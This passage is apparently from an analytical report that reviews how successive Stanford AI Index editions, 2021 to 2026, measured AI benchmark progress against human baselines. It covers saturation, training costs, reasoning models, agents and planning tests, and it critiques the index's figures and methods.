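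They added that, without better experiments, nobody could say people were still ahead either. Their study covers older language benchmarks, so it provides little direct evidence about OSWorld or GPQA Diamond. But a small sample is just as much of a problem for the human baseline on MATH, where people answered 20 of the 5,000 test problems.

A newer experiment shows how much recruitment alone can affect a human baseline. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Local students with English-language expertise, who were not native speakers, got 80.8% right. Native speakers recruited online got 68.5% if they described themselves as experts in English and 69.0% if they did not. The researchers suspected that the recruitment site had not made clear what kind of expertise they wanted. An AI system that scored 75% would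 reach 109% of the self-described experts' score but 93% of the students'.

Better documentation would at least let readers see such choices. Tedeschi and colleagues recommend that researchers train and pay participants properly, describe them, and publish each person's answers so that others can recalculate the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' knowledge of chemistry and biology, similarly requires the number of participants, their qualifications, the resources they had and how researchers recruited them. It also requires a reason if the human figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the AI figure. Under that rule, the AI Index would have to justify using the top score on MATH and the best students on MMMU.

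AI companies do not follow this standard consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports on three leading models from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. The companies included many of the recommended details only some of the time, and a few details appeared in none of the reports. The comparison covers test reporting in general, not only human baselines.

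### Does an imperfect baseline still show progress?

The best defence of the chart is that a fixed reference point shows how scores change even if it is set at the wrong level. Stanford HAI says it scales different tests to put them on "a common reference point", and that point does not have to be a perfect measure of human ability.

The arithmetic supports this defence. A different baseline multiplies every value on a line by the same number, so it cannot turn a rise into a fall or change the proportional growth from one year to the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's MMMU score is 12.8% higher than o1's whether the baseline is the worst, the medium or the best students. A different baseline does change the year in which the line crosses 100%, and how close one task appears to human level compared with another.

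But the baseline has to stay fixed, and the MMMU baseline changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Comparing the 94.7% in the 2025 edition with the 99.6% in the 2026 edition gives a gain of about 5 points. Using either baseline for both editions gives a gain of between 11 and 12 points, so the change of baseline hides more than half of the improvement.

The defence is also weaker than it seems, because raw scores show the same movement without any human baseline. The only reason to add a baseline is to learn how AI compares with people, and that comparison depends heavily on whether the people were olympiad medallists or students opening a program for the first time.

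## What did the 2021 and 2022 editions say about AI progress?

The 2021 and 2022 editions of the AI Index came out before ChatGPT, when most AI systems did only one kind of task. They described progress field by field, with a different leading system for nearly every test. AI had passed the human score on some of these tests and was catching up on others. The technical chapter grew from 39 pages in 2021 to 53 in 2022.

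### Images, language and speech in 2020

The technical chapter of the *2021 AI Index Report* begins with a highlight titled "Generative everything". The staff wrote that AI systems could now produce text, audio and images that people had trouble telling from real ones, at least in "some constrained applications". They had little measurement to support this. The chapter has no benchmark for generated audio, and its main measure for images, the Fréchet Inception Distance, relies on an AI model to estimate how much generated pictures differ from real ones. The staff acknowledged this weakness and described a slower, more expensive alternative in which people rate the pictures.

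Their second theme was that computer vision was becoming an industrial technology. Companies were spending more on computing power to train vision systems faster, and tools for real products were maturing. Scores on some of the largest benchmarks were flattening. On ImageNet, the best system's first guess was right for 90.2% of images in January 2021, compared with about 60% in late 2012. In face recognition, error rates on mug shots and visa photos had fallen from nearly 50% to a fraction of a percent in four years. Finding activities in long videos was much harder for AI systems. Drinking coffee was the hardest activity to find, and the score for rock-paper-scissors had more than doubled but was still only 15.2%.

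Language systems were improving faster than researchers could write tests for them. SuperGLUE had replaced an easier benchmark in May 2019, and Microsoft's DeBERTa model already scored 90.3, just above the human baseline of 89.8. AI Index staff pointed out that the model's score was an average, so people could still be ahead on individual tasks. AI systems took 25 months to get from an early score of 67.75 to the human level on SQuAD 1.1, but only 10 months from a similar starting score on the harder SQuAD 2.0.

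At a workshop the AI Index hosted in 2019, Christopher Potts warned that such comparisons with people often underestimate human performance, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). He added that systems with high scores on narrow tasks often fail when the examples are made slightly trickier.

The chapter's pages on speech show how much a benchmark can leave out. The best systems got only about 2% of words wrong on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. But when Stanford researchers tested five large companies' speech-to-text services on recorded interviews, the services averaged 19 errors per hundred words for white speakers and 35 for Black speakers.

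### Biology and GPT-3

The staff also asked AI experts to name the most impressive advance of 2020. AlphaFold and GPT-3 were by far the two most common answers.

AlphaFold, from Google's AI company DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Two versions won the 2018 and 2020 rounds of a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet revealed. The AI Index called this a significant breakthrough on a problem that biologists had studied for decades.

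In another example from biology, scientists submitted more than 2,000 molecular designs in the first week of a project to find a COVID-19 drug. The startup PostEra used machine learning to plan how to make them, and finished in under 48 hours. Human chemists would have needed three to four weeks, according to the report. This comes closer to measuring useful work than most of the chapter's scores, but it is a single case.

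GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. It could do tasks for which it had no specific training, sometimes after seeing only a few examples. It beat specialised systems on some tasks, though not on the SuperGLUE or SQuAD 2.0 benchmarks. The AI Index staff saw that GPT-3 was difficult to measure, because one score had been enough for a model with one purpose, but users kept discovering new things GPT-3 could do. The staff expected researchers to develop new kinds of benchmark and promised to track them.

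### How did the scores change from one edition to the next?

The table shows the best AI scores in the two editions. The last column gives the relative score for the 2022 edition.

| Benchmark | 2021 edition | 2022 edition | Human score | Relative score, 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (top-1) | 90.2% | 90.9% | Not given | – |
| ImageNet (top-5) | Almost 99% | 99.0% | 94.9% | 104% |
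| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 95.4 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 105% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 93.0 | 93.2 | 89.5 | 104% |
| SuperGLUE | 90.3 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 101% |
| aNLI | Not included | 91.9% | 92.9% | 99% |
| VQA | 76.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% | 99% |
| VCR | 70.5 | 72.0 | 85.0 | 85% |

On benchmarks where AI was already ahead of people, scores rose by less than 1 point. The largest gain was 3.4 points on VQA, which left AI 1 point behind people. On VCR, AI gained 1.5 points and was still 13 points behind. The staff thought researchers might have to invent new techniques to make significant progress on VCR.

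Both editions show AI behind people on visual question answering (VQA), which also conflicts with the 2024 edition, where AI takes the lead in 2020. The 2022 edition's figure comes from the yearly VQA Challenge and may have been slightly out of date, given the Alibaba team's results from November 2021.

### How much did extra training data help?

The first technical highlight in Stanford AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) is that the best systems on 9 of 10 benchmarks had used extra training data, from outside the benchmark's own training set. For example, developers could train an image classifier on social media photographs before training it on ImageNet. The staff concluded that this trend favoured companies with access to vast datasets.

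The chapter covers far more than ten benchmarks. The count probably refers to those whose charts show the best results with and without extra data separately. The differences between the two vary widely:

| Benchmark | Best with extra data | Best without |
|---|---|---|
| English–German translation (BLEU, overlap with a human translation) | 35.1 | 31.3 |
| ImageNet (top-1) | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| COCO, finding objects in images (average precision) | 79.5% | 77.1% |
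| Summaries of PubMed papers (ROUGE-1, overlap with a human summary) | 48.3 | 47.8 |
| Summaries of arXiv papers (ROUGE-1) | 46.7 | 47.2 |

On ImageNet, the best system with extra data made about a quarter fewer errors than the best one without. On the PubMed summaries the difference was tiny, and on the arXiv summaries the system without extra data did better. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the data, because the systems can also differ in design and size.

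### Which language tasks were still hard?

"AI has not mastered complex language tasks, yet" is another highlight of the 2022 edition. AI outscored people by 1% to 5% on SuperGLUE and SQuAD, which the staff called basic reading comprehension. Their main example of a harder task was abductive inference, finding the most plausible explanation for incomplete evidence. For example, if Jenny comes home to a messy house and remembers leaving a window open, she may conclude that a burglar got in.

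The aNLI benchmark tests this kind of reasoning. People led the best system by 9 percentage points in 2019 and by 1 point in 2021, with people at 92.9% and the system at 91.87%. But *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), the paper that introduced the task, reports a human score of 91.4%, which would put AI slightly ahead in 2021. A switch between these two human baselines could explain why the 2023 and 2024 editions disagree about when AI passed people on this task.

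ReClor, a set of logical reasoning questions from the entrance exam for American and Canadian law schools, provides better evidence that AI still had trouble with complex language. The best systems scored 91.8% on its easy questions and 69.3% on its hard ones, though the chapter gives no human score for comparison. By January 2025, however, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) included language among the many fields in which AI had matched or exceeded people on benchmarks.

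### Was AI learning more general skills?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards, such as points in a game. The AI Index described a shift from mastering one game towards more general skills. It cited results on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which software keeps generating new levels, so a system cannot succeed by memorising them. The best score in 2021 was 129% higher than in 2019.

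This large percentage partly reflects a low starting point, since the score rose from about 0.28 to 0.64. The Stanford AI Index described the result as a sign of future systems "that can learn to think more broadly", but 16 video games are limited evidence for that conclusion.

The chapter also covers 57 older Atari games, scored on a scale where random play is 0% and average human play is 100%, so guessing earns no credit. The best system averaged about 9,620%, nearly double the previous record, and learned from one-hundredth as much play. But a few very high scores can raise the average a great deal, so it does not show that the system beat people at every game.

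The chess comparison is less sound. According to the staff, the best chess program exceeded the highest rating of Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, by 24%. Like Arena scores, chess ratings have no meaningful zero, so the percentage means little. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the lead to 18% without changing anything about the players. The difference of 699 points is more informative, because under the rating formula the program would be expected to win about 98% of the points against Carlsen. This is still a rough estimate, since the program's rating came from games against other programs and Carlsen's came from games against people.

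### How far did training costs fall?

The 2022 AI Index also reported that the cost of training an image classifier had fallen 63.6% since 2018, and that training times had "improved by 94.4%". The costs are for training a system to 93% accuracy on ImageNet. The lowest was $1,112.60 in 2017, $7.43 in 2020 and $4.59 in 2021.

The size of the fall depends heavily on the starting year. The cost fell by 99.6% from 2017 to 2021, but by only 63.6% from 2018 to 2021. These figures imply a cost of about $12.60 in 2018, so almost all of the fall happened in the first year. The staff gave the total fall since 2017 as a factor of 223, although their own figures give 242. The data source also changed, because the project that had collected the costs stopped in March 2020 and a researcher gathered the 2021 figure by hand.

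Training time fell by about 96%, from 6.2 minutes in 2018 to 13.8 seconds in 2021, slightly more than the 94.4% in the highlight. Much of the gain came from more hardware. On average, the fastest systems in the competition used about seven times as many specialised chips in late 2021 as in late 2018.

These figures show how much cheaper an old task had become, not how much it cost to build the most capable models. The 2021 edition noted that only a limited number of organisations could afford to train a model like GPT-3.

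The chapter's last highlight, also about prices, comes from a survey of robotics researchers. The median price of a robotic arm fell from $42,000 in 2017 to $22,600 in 2021, but the survey did not measure whether the arms had become more capable.

### How did the staff judge progress?

For most tests, the staff charted the best published score of each year, as they did in later editions. They found scores on leaderboards and by searching the research literature and Papers with Code, a website that matched papers with benchmark results. For many charts, they dated a result by the first version of a paper but took the score from the latest version, so a score that improved in a later revision could appear too early on the chart.

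The resulting lines showed very different measures. One showed the average error in locating a person's joints, which fell from 16 centimetres in 2014 to 1.9 in 2021. Others showed word errors, chess ratings or the overlap between a computer's translation and a human one.

The leading systems also differed. In the 2022 edition, Microsoft's Florence led on ImageNet's top-5 measure, a Facebook model led on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and DeepMind's MuZero led on Procgen.

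The *2021 AI Index Report* also includes a more careful measurement of progress. Lars Kotthoff, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, studied programs that solve a type of logic puzzle with uses in circuit design and scheduling. He ran 15 programs from competitions held between 2016 and 2020 on the same 400 problems and hardware. The best programs hardly improved from 2016 to 2018, but improved a lot in 2019 and 2020. The middle-ranked program of 2019 outperformed the winners of all three earlier years.

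Faster computers could not explain the improvement, because the problems and hardware were identical. Most of the chapter's other charts, by contrast, compare scores that different teams obtained in different ways. The 2022 edition has no section on this kind of reasoning, so the comparison did not become a yearly series.

### What was missing from the two editions?

Neither edition has a chart that compares different fields with human performance on a single scale. Some individual charts show human scores, but many do not. Neither edition ranks general-purpose models or compares the leading companies' models on a common set of tests.

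The staff had seen the need for such comparisons when they wrote about GPT-3, but the 2022 technical chapter has no section on general-purpose language models. These models appear mainly in a new chapter on ethics, where the staff reported that a model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) produced 29% more toxic text in tests than a much smaller one from 2018. Stanford HAI's announcement of the edition, *The 2022 AI Index* (2022), also highlighted ethics, along with investment and new technical capabilities.

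The 2022 technical chapter includes neither MMLU, published in 2020, nor MATH, published in 2021. The staff added both to the combined chart in 2024, with results going back to the early years. Readers who compare editions will therefore see the MATH line start low in 2021, showing a weakness for which the 2022 edition had no figure.

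## Why did the 2023 edition report marginal gains, and what changed in 2024?

The 2023 edition covers 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year. Yet the edition reported that yearly improvement on many benchmarks "continues to be marginal" and that benchmarks were becoming saturated faster than before. Stanford HAI listed this finding second among the report's takeaways. The 2024 edition dropped most of the benchmarks behind the finding and added harder ones.

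### How small were the gains?

The finding of marginal gains comes from Stanford HAI's summary chart of 23 benchmarks in the 2023 edition. The median improvement was 42.4% since each benchmark's launch but only 4% in the latest year covered, and 16 of the 23 improved by less than 5% that year.

The chart's bars have no numbers, but scores elsewhere in the chapter and in the neighbouring editions give the gains in points for nine of the benchmarks, at least in part. A dash marks a figure missing from these editions.

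| Benchmark | Task | Best score, 2023 edition | Gain since first charted year | Gain in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (top-1) | Labelling photographs | 91.0% | 27.7 (since 2012) | 0.1 |
| COCO | Finding objects in images | 81.9% | 26 (since 2015) | 2.4 |
| aNLI | Finding the likeliest explanation | 93.7% | about 10 (since 2019) | 1.8 |
| SuperGLUE | Understanding English | 91.3 | – | 0.3 |
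| VCR | Explaining what happens in an image | 75.6 | – | 3.6 |
| MPII | Locating people's joints | 94.3% | – | 0.2 (since 2020) |
| Cityscapes | Labelling each pixel of street scenes | 86.5% | 23.4 (since 2014) | – |
| ReClor | Logical reasoning | 80.6% | 18 (since 2020) | – |
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 75.2% | 42.8 (since 2019) | – |

The 2019 score for MMLU predates the test itself and appears to belong to GPT-2, an older model that researchers tested later.

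The median gain for the year would probably have been even lower if the staff had included every benchmark they looked at. They left out SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0 because nobody had posted a new record on either. Vanessa Parli of the steering committee told Stanford HAI that the team had analysed about 50 benchmarks and used just over 20, leaving some out because they showed so little progress.

Some small score gains meant much lower error rates. On VoxCeleb, which tests whether a system can match a voice to a speaker, the best error rate fell by two-thirds in one year, from 0.42% to 0.14%.

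The staff gave no figures for the other half of the finding, that saturation was speeding up, but other sources offer some support. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected data on 3,765 vision and language benchmarks and found that a large fraction quickly came close to saturation. This shows that fast saturation was common, but not that it was getting faster. *Plotting Progress in AI*, a blog post by the company Contextual AI, gives an example of acceleration in which GLUE became saturated within a year and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, even sooner.

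### Why did the scores miss the year's advances?

Scores on many of the old benchmarks had little room left to improve, and the 23 benchmarks largely did not test the most striking new abilities of 2022.

The staff did not include UCF-101, a video generation benchmark, in their chart of marginal gains. The benchmark uses an AI classifier to estimate the quality of generated clips. Meta's Make-A-Video scored 82.55 in 2022, while the five earliest systems in the chapter's UCF-101 chart all scored below 33.

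Systems were also becoming more versatile, which a list of separate records does not capture. In 2022, Microsoft's BEiT-3 set records on nine tests of vision and language. It beat the previous records by only 0.18% to 6.44%, but those records had been held by seven different models.

The chapter's benchmark charts don't include ChatGPT. The staff instead asked GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT to explain the major accomplishments of Theodore Roosevelt's presidency. GPT-2 produced mostly gibberish. GPT-3 credited him with leading the country out of the Great Depression, which was Franklin Roosevelt's work. ChatGPT listed seven accomplishments and made one factual error, about the Grand Canyon.

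This demonstration is vivid, but it is weak evidence because it uses a single question. The staff also chose the smallest GPT-2 and one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, which probably made the older generations look worse than they were. Still, readers could learn more about what had changed from these three answers than from SuperGLUE's 0.3-point rise.

### What did the staff say about hallucination and planning?

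The staff wrote that generative AI had broken into "the public consciousness" with ChatGPT and image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. They warned that such systems could hallucinate, confidently giving untrue or incoherent answers, which made them hard to rely on for critical uses. The chapter did not measure how often this happened.

The 2023 edition had better data on planning. Valmeekam and colleagues had tested three language models on Blocksworld, a set of puzzles that require arranging coloured blocks in a given order. GPT-3, a version of it trained to follow instructions, and the open model BLOOM produced correct plans for between 0.5% and 5% of the puzzles. When the researchers changed only the order in which they listed the parts of a goal, the two GPT-3 models were correct about 77% of the time.

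The AI Index staff concluded that these models "lack human reasoning capabilities", which is a broad conclusion to draw from puzzles about blocks. In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI reported that GPT-4 found correct plans for about 34% of 600 Blocksworld problems, compared with about 7% for the instruction-trained GPT-3. Planning was still a weakness, but GPT-4's success rate was about five times as high.

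### Were broader test suites the answer?

In the 2023 edition, the staff pointed to two new test suites as the research community's response to saturation. A group of 442 authors from 132 institutions assembled BIG-bench, which has 204 tasks in subjects from linguistics and childhood development to biology and software. Stanford researchers built the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) to judge models by common standards. Parli praised HELM for considering fairness, toxicity, efficiency and robustness as well as accuracy. But the 2023 chapter has no chart of results from either suite.

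In 2024 the staff added a ten-test version of HELM, but not BIG-bench. They ranked models by "mean win rate", the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over the tests. GPT-4 came first with 0.96. A win rate is useful for ranking models at one moment but poor for measuring progress over years, because GPT-4's win rate falls if stronger models enter the comparison, even though GPT-4 has not changed.

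HELM also reuses existing benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, so it has their faults too. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) rates an earlier version of HELM as extremely broad and one of the better large test suites. But it finds that the scores do little to explain or predict what a model can do, because they only compare models on a particular and "ultimately arbitrary" set of tasks.

### Where was AI ahead of people in 2024?

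After reporting little improvement on its tests in 2023, the AI Index said in 2024 that the tests had to change. The 2024 edition's first highlight was "AI beats humans on some tasks, but not on all", and most of the evidence that AI did not beat humans on every task came from benchmarks new to the report.

The table shows scores for both sides. Those for ImageNet, VQA and SuperGLUE come from the previous two editions.

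| Benchmark | Task | Best AI score | Human score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (top-5) | Image classification | 99.0% | 94.9% | +4.1 |
| VQA | Questions about images | 84.3% | 80.8% | +3.5 |
| SuperGLUE | English understanding | 91.3 | 89.8 | +1.5 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 90.0% | 89.8% | +0.2 |
| VCR | Visual commonsense reasoning | 81.6 | 85.0 | −3.4 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 84.3% | 90% | −5.7 |
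| MMMU | College questions with images | 59.4% | 82.6% | −23.2 |
| ConceptARC | Abstract visual puzzles | 69% | 95% | −26 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 41.0% | 72.5% | −31.5 |

Where AI beat humans, its lead was small, but it trailed them by a wide margin on the newest tests. The size of the gap on GPQA depends on whether the correct expert score is the 72.5% in the chart or the 65% in the text. GPT-4 scored far below both, even with web search.

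The introduction to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* singles out Google's Gemini Ultra as the first language model to reach human level on MMLU. This lead received the most attention, though it was the smallest, at only 0.2 points above the estimated expert score.

The tests on which AI had passed people also tended to be the older ones. AI was ahead on seven of the nine benchmarks in the edition's human-performance chart, and the staff had already dropped six of those seven from the rest of the chapter, either that year or the year before. They still tracked both of the benchmarks on which AI was behind, VCR and MATH. Because the staff retire saturated tests, the chapter's current benchmarks will naturally tend to show AI behind people, however capable it is.

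### Which benchmarks did the staff replace?

Of the 23 benchmarks in the 2023 edition's chart, only MMLU and VCR still had their own sections in the 2024 edition, which listed 15 of the retired benchmarks in a table. Scores on 12 of those 15 had not improved since 2022. Scores on the other three had improved by 0.23% (Cityscapes), 1.54% (ImageNet) and 1.90% (Kvasir-SEG, a test of outlining growths in medical images).

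The staff gave two possible reasons for such stagnation: either AI's abilities had reached a plateau or researchers had moved on to harder problems. The second fits the evidence better. SST-5, one of the retired tests, asks systems to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. Its record of 59.8% left plenty of room for improvement, but nobody beat it in 2023. The two benchmarks that were kept improved a lot that year. The best MMLU score rose by 14.8 points, and the best VCR score rose by 6.0 points, compared with 3.6 the year before. These benchmarks may have been kept because they had room to improve, but their gains are hard to reconcile with a general plateau.

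Another chart in the 2024 edition makes the slowdown harder to date. It lists a yearly improvement of 1.84% for VQA, but the table of retired tests shows none. Its figure for COCO, 3.02%, is the relative rise from 79.5% to 81.9% between the 2022 and 2023 editions, so the chart seems to show the last improvement on each benchmark, which in some cases happened in 2022. If so, the best VQA score in 2021 was about 82.8%, which is 3 points higher than the 2022 edition reported and above the human baseline.

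The staff added 18 benchmarks, 13 of them introduced in 2023, to better cover coding, advanced reasoning and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. One of them, SWE-bench, consists of 2,294 real problems from software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A system has to fix each problem by changing the project's code. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, solving 4.8% of the problems when the testers told it which files to change. It solved only 1.96% when a search tool picked the files.

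Agents' results varied widely by task. MLAgentBench tests whether agents can do machine learning research. Some agents succeeded more than 80% of the time at improving a program that classifies papers, but every agent scored 0% at training a small language model.

The staff now had figures on hallucination as well as a warning. They cited research on the HaluEval benchmark, which reported that ChatGPT made up unverifiable information in about 19.5% of its responses.

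However, some of the new tests were almost saturated when they entered the report. The staff added GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems on which the best system already scored 97%. They also added HumanEval, where the best system solved all but six of the 164 programming problems (96.3%). Both benchmarks date from 2021, so adding them recorded the progress made since then, but they could show little further progress in later editions.

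### Why did the staff turn to human votes?

Most benchmarks need an answer key, which essays and pictures don't have. The 2024 edition therefore included several tests in which people judge AI output. The best known is Arena, which had collected more than 200,000 votes by early 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in first place.

For image generators, the staff used HEIM, a Stanford benchmark with human raters, because automatic scores for images are often inaccurate. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 best matched the text of requests, while Dreamlike Photoreal produced the most realistic, attractive and original images.

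Votes can also compare models with people. On VisIT-Bench, a test of following instructions about images, GPT-4V was rated 1,349 and the human reference answers were rated 1,338. Under the usual formula for such ratings, an 11-point lead means that GPT-4V would win only about 52% of comparisons.

The staff explained the change by writing that public feeling about AI was becoming more important in tracking its progress. But people's preferences are not a reliable guide to whether an answer is correct. TruthfulQA, another benchmark added that year, has about 800 questions, many about common misconceptions. A voter who shares a misconception could prefer the model that repeats it. Votes are more informative about qualities people can judge for themselves, such as clear writing, than about facts they do not know.

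### Are harder tests enough?

Nestor Maslej, the report's editor-in-chief at the time, saw no sign of a plateau. In Marketplace's *AI is surpassing humans in several areas, Stanford report says* (2024), he said that AI would eventually pass people on the remaining tasks too. He said companies were still getting better results by building larger systems, though he considered it an open question how long that would last. He was more concerned about whether researchers could develop tests fast enough to keep up. He also thought that most benchmarks had been too narrow, and wanted to see how flexibly AI systems could think, but found it hard to imagine a benchmark for that.

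The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a more basic objection, which harder questions alone would not resolve. In *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024), a response to a headline about the report in the journal Nature, she argued that a system can beat people on a benchmark named after an ability without beating them at the ability itself. The system may have been trained on the test questions, learned patterns from very similar ones, or exploited accidental clues. One system that seemed to recognise skin cancer in photographs was partly relying on rulers, which appeared more often in pictures of malignant growths. Even a high score obtained without these shortcuts may not predict how well an AI system works outside the test, though it often does for people.

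This objection applies to the 2024 edition's wording. For example, the staff used results from one benchmark to say that AI had surpassed people at "natural language inference". Mitchell cited a study in which a system scored well on a different test of the same ability by learning which keywords tended to go with the right answers.

Mitchell wanted researchers to control for such shortcuts and to vary the wording of questions and the concepts behind them. ConceptARC, from Mitchell's research group, uses puzzles to test whether a system has grasped an abstract idea. The AI Index staff featured it in the 2024 edition, and its results give some support to both sides of the argument. GPT-4 scored 26 points below people, a much larger gap than on MATH or VCR, but it solved more than two-thirds of the puzzles.

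## What did the 2025 and 2026 editions conclude?

Both editions report rapid progress. The 2025 edition's first technical highlight is "AI masters new benchmarks faster than ever", and the 2026 edition's first takeaway is that AI capability is accelerating. Over the same period, the staff became much more critical of the benchmarks they use to measure progress.

### How quickly did AI master the new benchmarks?

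The 2025 claim rests on MMMU, GPQA and SWE-bench, three tests from 2023. Stanford HAI reports that in a year the best score rose by 18.8 points on MMMU, to 78.2%, by 48.9 points on GPQA Diamond, to 87.7%, and by even more on SWE-bench. The 2024 edition's chart still showed people ahead of AI on two tests, MATH and VCR. AI has since passed them on MATH, and in July 2024 a model matched the human score of 85 on VCR.

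The chapter does not make the comparison with older benchmarks that "faster than ever" implies. Progress on GPQA was very fast, but not clearly a record. OpenAI's o3 beat the expert baseline about 13 months after researchers published the benchmark in November 2023, while AI systems took only 10 months to go from an early score to the human level on SQuAD 2.0.

Much of the year's progress also came from a single model, OpenAI's o3. OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024, and only selected researchers and developers had access to it when the staff wrote the chapter. The company's previous model, o1, scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, below the expert baseline, so the edition could not have reported that AI had passed the experts without o3.

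### What did extra computation add?

Both o1 and o3 work through a problem in steps and check their answers before replying. The staff call this test-time compute, because the extra computation happens while the model is answering and not while it is being trained. They compared o1 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers more directly:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
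| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% | 2.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 77.3% | 26.7 |
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% | 34.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 65.1 |

The gains were largest in competition mathematics, where one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. MMLU depends more on knowledge, and GPT-4o's score on it was already high enough to leave little room for improvement.

OpenAI charged six times as much per token (a word or piece of a word) for o1 as for GPT-4o. The difference per question could be larger, because a model that reasons at length also produces more text. Users waited 29.7 seconds for the first token of o1's answer, compared with 0.72 seconds for GPT-4o. That is about 41 times as long, although the figure in the edition's highlights is 30 times.

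A model's score now also depended on how much computation the tester paid for. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that each follow a different rule, o3 scored 75.7% within the benchmark's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with a larger budget. A rise in the best score from one year to the next can therefore reflect higher spending as well as better models.

### Small models and video

Smaller models were catching up with the large models of earlier years. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had passed the same threshold with 3.8 billion, about 1/142 as many. Models of that size are cheaper to run and can be faster.

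Small models still trailed the best, however. The 60% threshold was low by then, and the top score was 92.3%. MMLU's questions had also been public since 2020, so contamination may explain some of the improvement.

The evidence on video was weaker. The staff wrote that AI-generated videos were of much higher quality in 2024 than in 2023, and listed new systems such as OpenAI's Sora, which could make clips of up to 20 seconds. Their main figures came from Google's own tests of its Veo 2 model, in which viewers preferred Veo 2 to a version of Sora in 58.8% of comparisons and Sora in 26.7%, with the rest tied. The staff also included pictures from AI videos of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti, a popular informal test, to show that these videos had become far more realistic.

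In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI went further and reported that video models were starting to capture how objects behave. Google DeepMind had tested Veo 3 on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, such as solving a maze or showing whether an object floats. The researchers generated more than 18,000 videos and found that Veo 3 consistently beat Veo 2 on the tasks they scored. Specialised systems were still better at most individual tasks. Veo 3 also had the highest score on VBench-2.0, which tests whether generated videos follow physics and common sense, but that score was only 66.7%.

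### Agents against human experts

RE-Bench, released in 2024, tests how well AI agents do machine learning research. It has seven open-ended tasks, such as speeding up a program for graphics chips and training the old language model GPT-2 to answer questions. More than 60 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. The researchers compared the experts' results with those of agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-preview, an early version of o1. They normalised the scores to average them across tasks.

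People and agents had the same time budgets, calculated as the time limit per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts. An agent could therefore spend 32 hours on many short attempts and keep its best result. The people worked in eight-hour attempts, so their score at 32 hours presumably reflects the best of four attempts, not one person working for 32 hours.

| Time budget | Result |
|---|---|
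| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were slightly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the agents |

The staff concluded that agents had an advantage on short tasks and people on long ones. The agents could write one type of graphics-chip program faster than any of the experts. But if the 32-hour result combines attempts by different people, the experts' lead may partly come from the variety of their ideas, which would make it weaker evidence of how well one person keeps improving over several days.

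RE-Bench was still more informative than a single score because it showed that the winner depended on the time available. The 2026 chapter does not include RE-Bench results, so readers cannot tell whether newer agents closed the gap at 32 hours.

### Was planning still a weakness?

"Complex reasoning remains a problem" is another highlight of the 2025 edition. The staff wrote that language models could not reliably solve arithmetic and planning problems, even though logical methods can find provably correct solutions to them. The models had particular trouble with problems larger than those in their training data.

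In the 2024 edition, GPT-4 had solved about 34% of the block-stacking puzzles in Blocksworld, and o1-preview now solved 97.8%. But its score fell to 52.8% when researchers disguised the wording of the puzzles without changing their logic. The staff put o1's success rate at 23.6% on puzzles that required at least 20 steps.

In the 2026 edition, the staff compared language models with LAMA, a conventional planning program that searches systematically through possible moves. The test has 45 problems in each of eight domains, such as transporting packages and stacking blocks. The chapter gives the results by domain, and adding them up produces these totals:

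| System | Ordinary wording, out of 360 | Disguised wording, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 matched LAMA, the conventional program, on problems with ordinary wording, a large improvement for a language model. When the wording was disguised, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems, while LAMA solved exactly as many as before. GPT-5 apparently still used the meaning of the words as a clue, whereas LAMA uses only the rules. Lynch lists multi-step planning among the tasks on which AI lags, but these totals support that mainly for the disguised problems.

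### The new hard tests of 2025

By 2025, the best systems scored above 90% on several older benchmarks, so the AI Index added tests meant to stay difficult. One of these, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,700 questions from dozens of academic subjects, written by professors and other experts. The best model in the 2025 edition, o1, answered 8.8% correctly, and GPT-4o answered 3.1%.

These scores were low partly because of how the researchers built the test. They tried each question on leading models and kept only those that none of the models could answer, so the low first scores are weaker evidence of AI's general limits than they seem.

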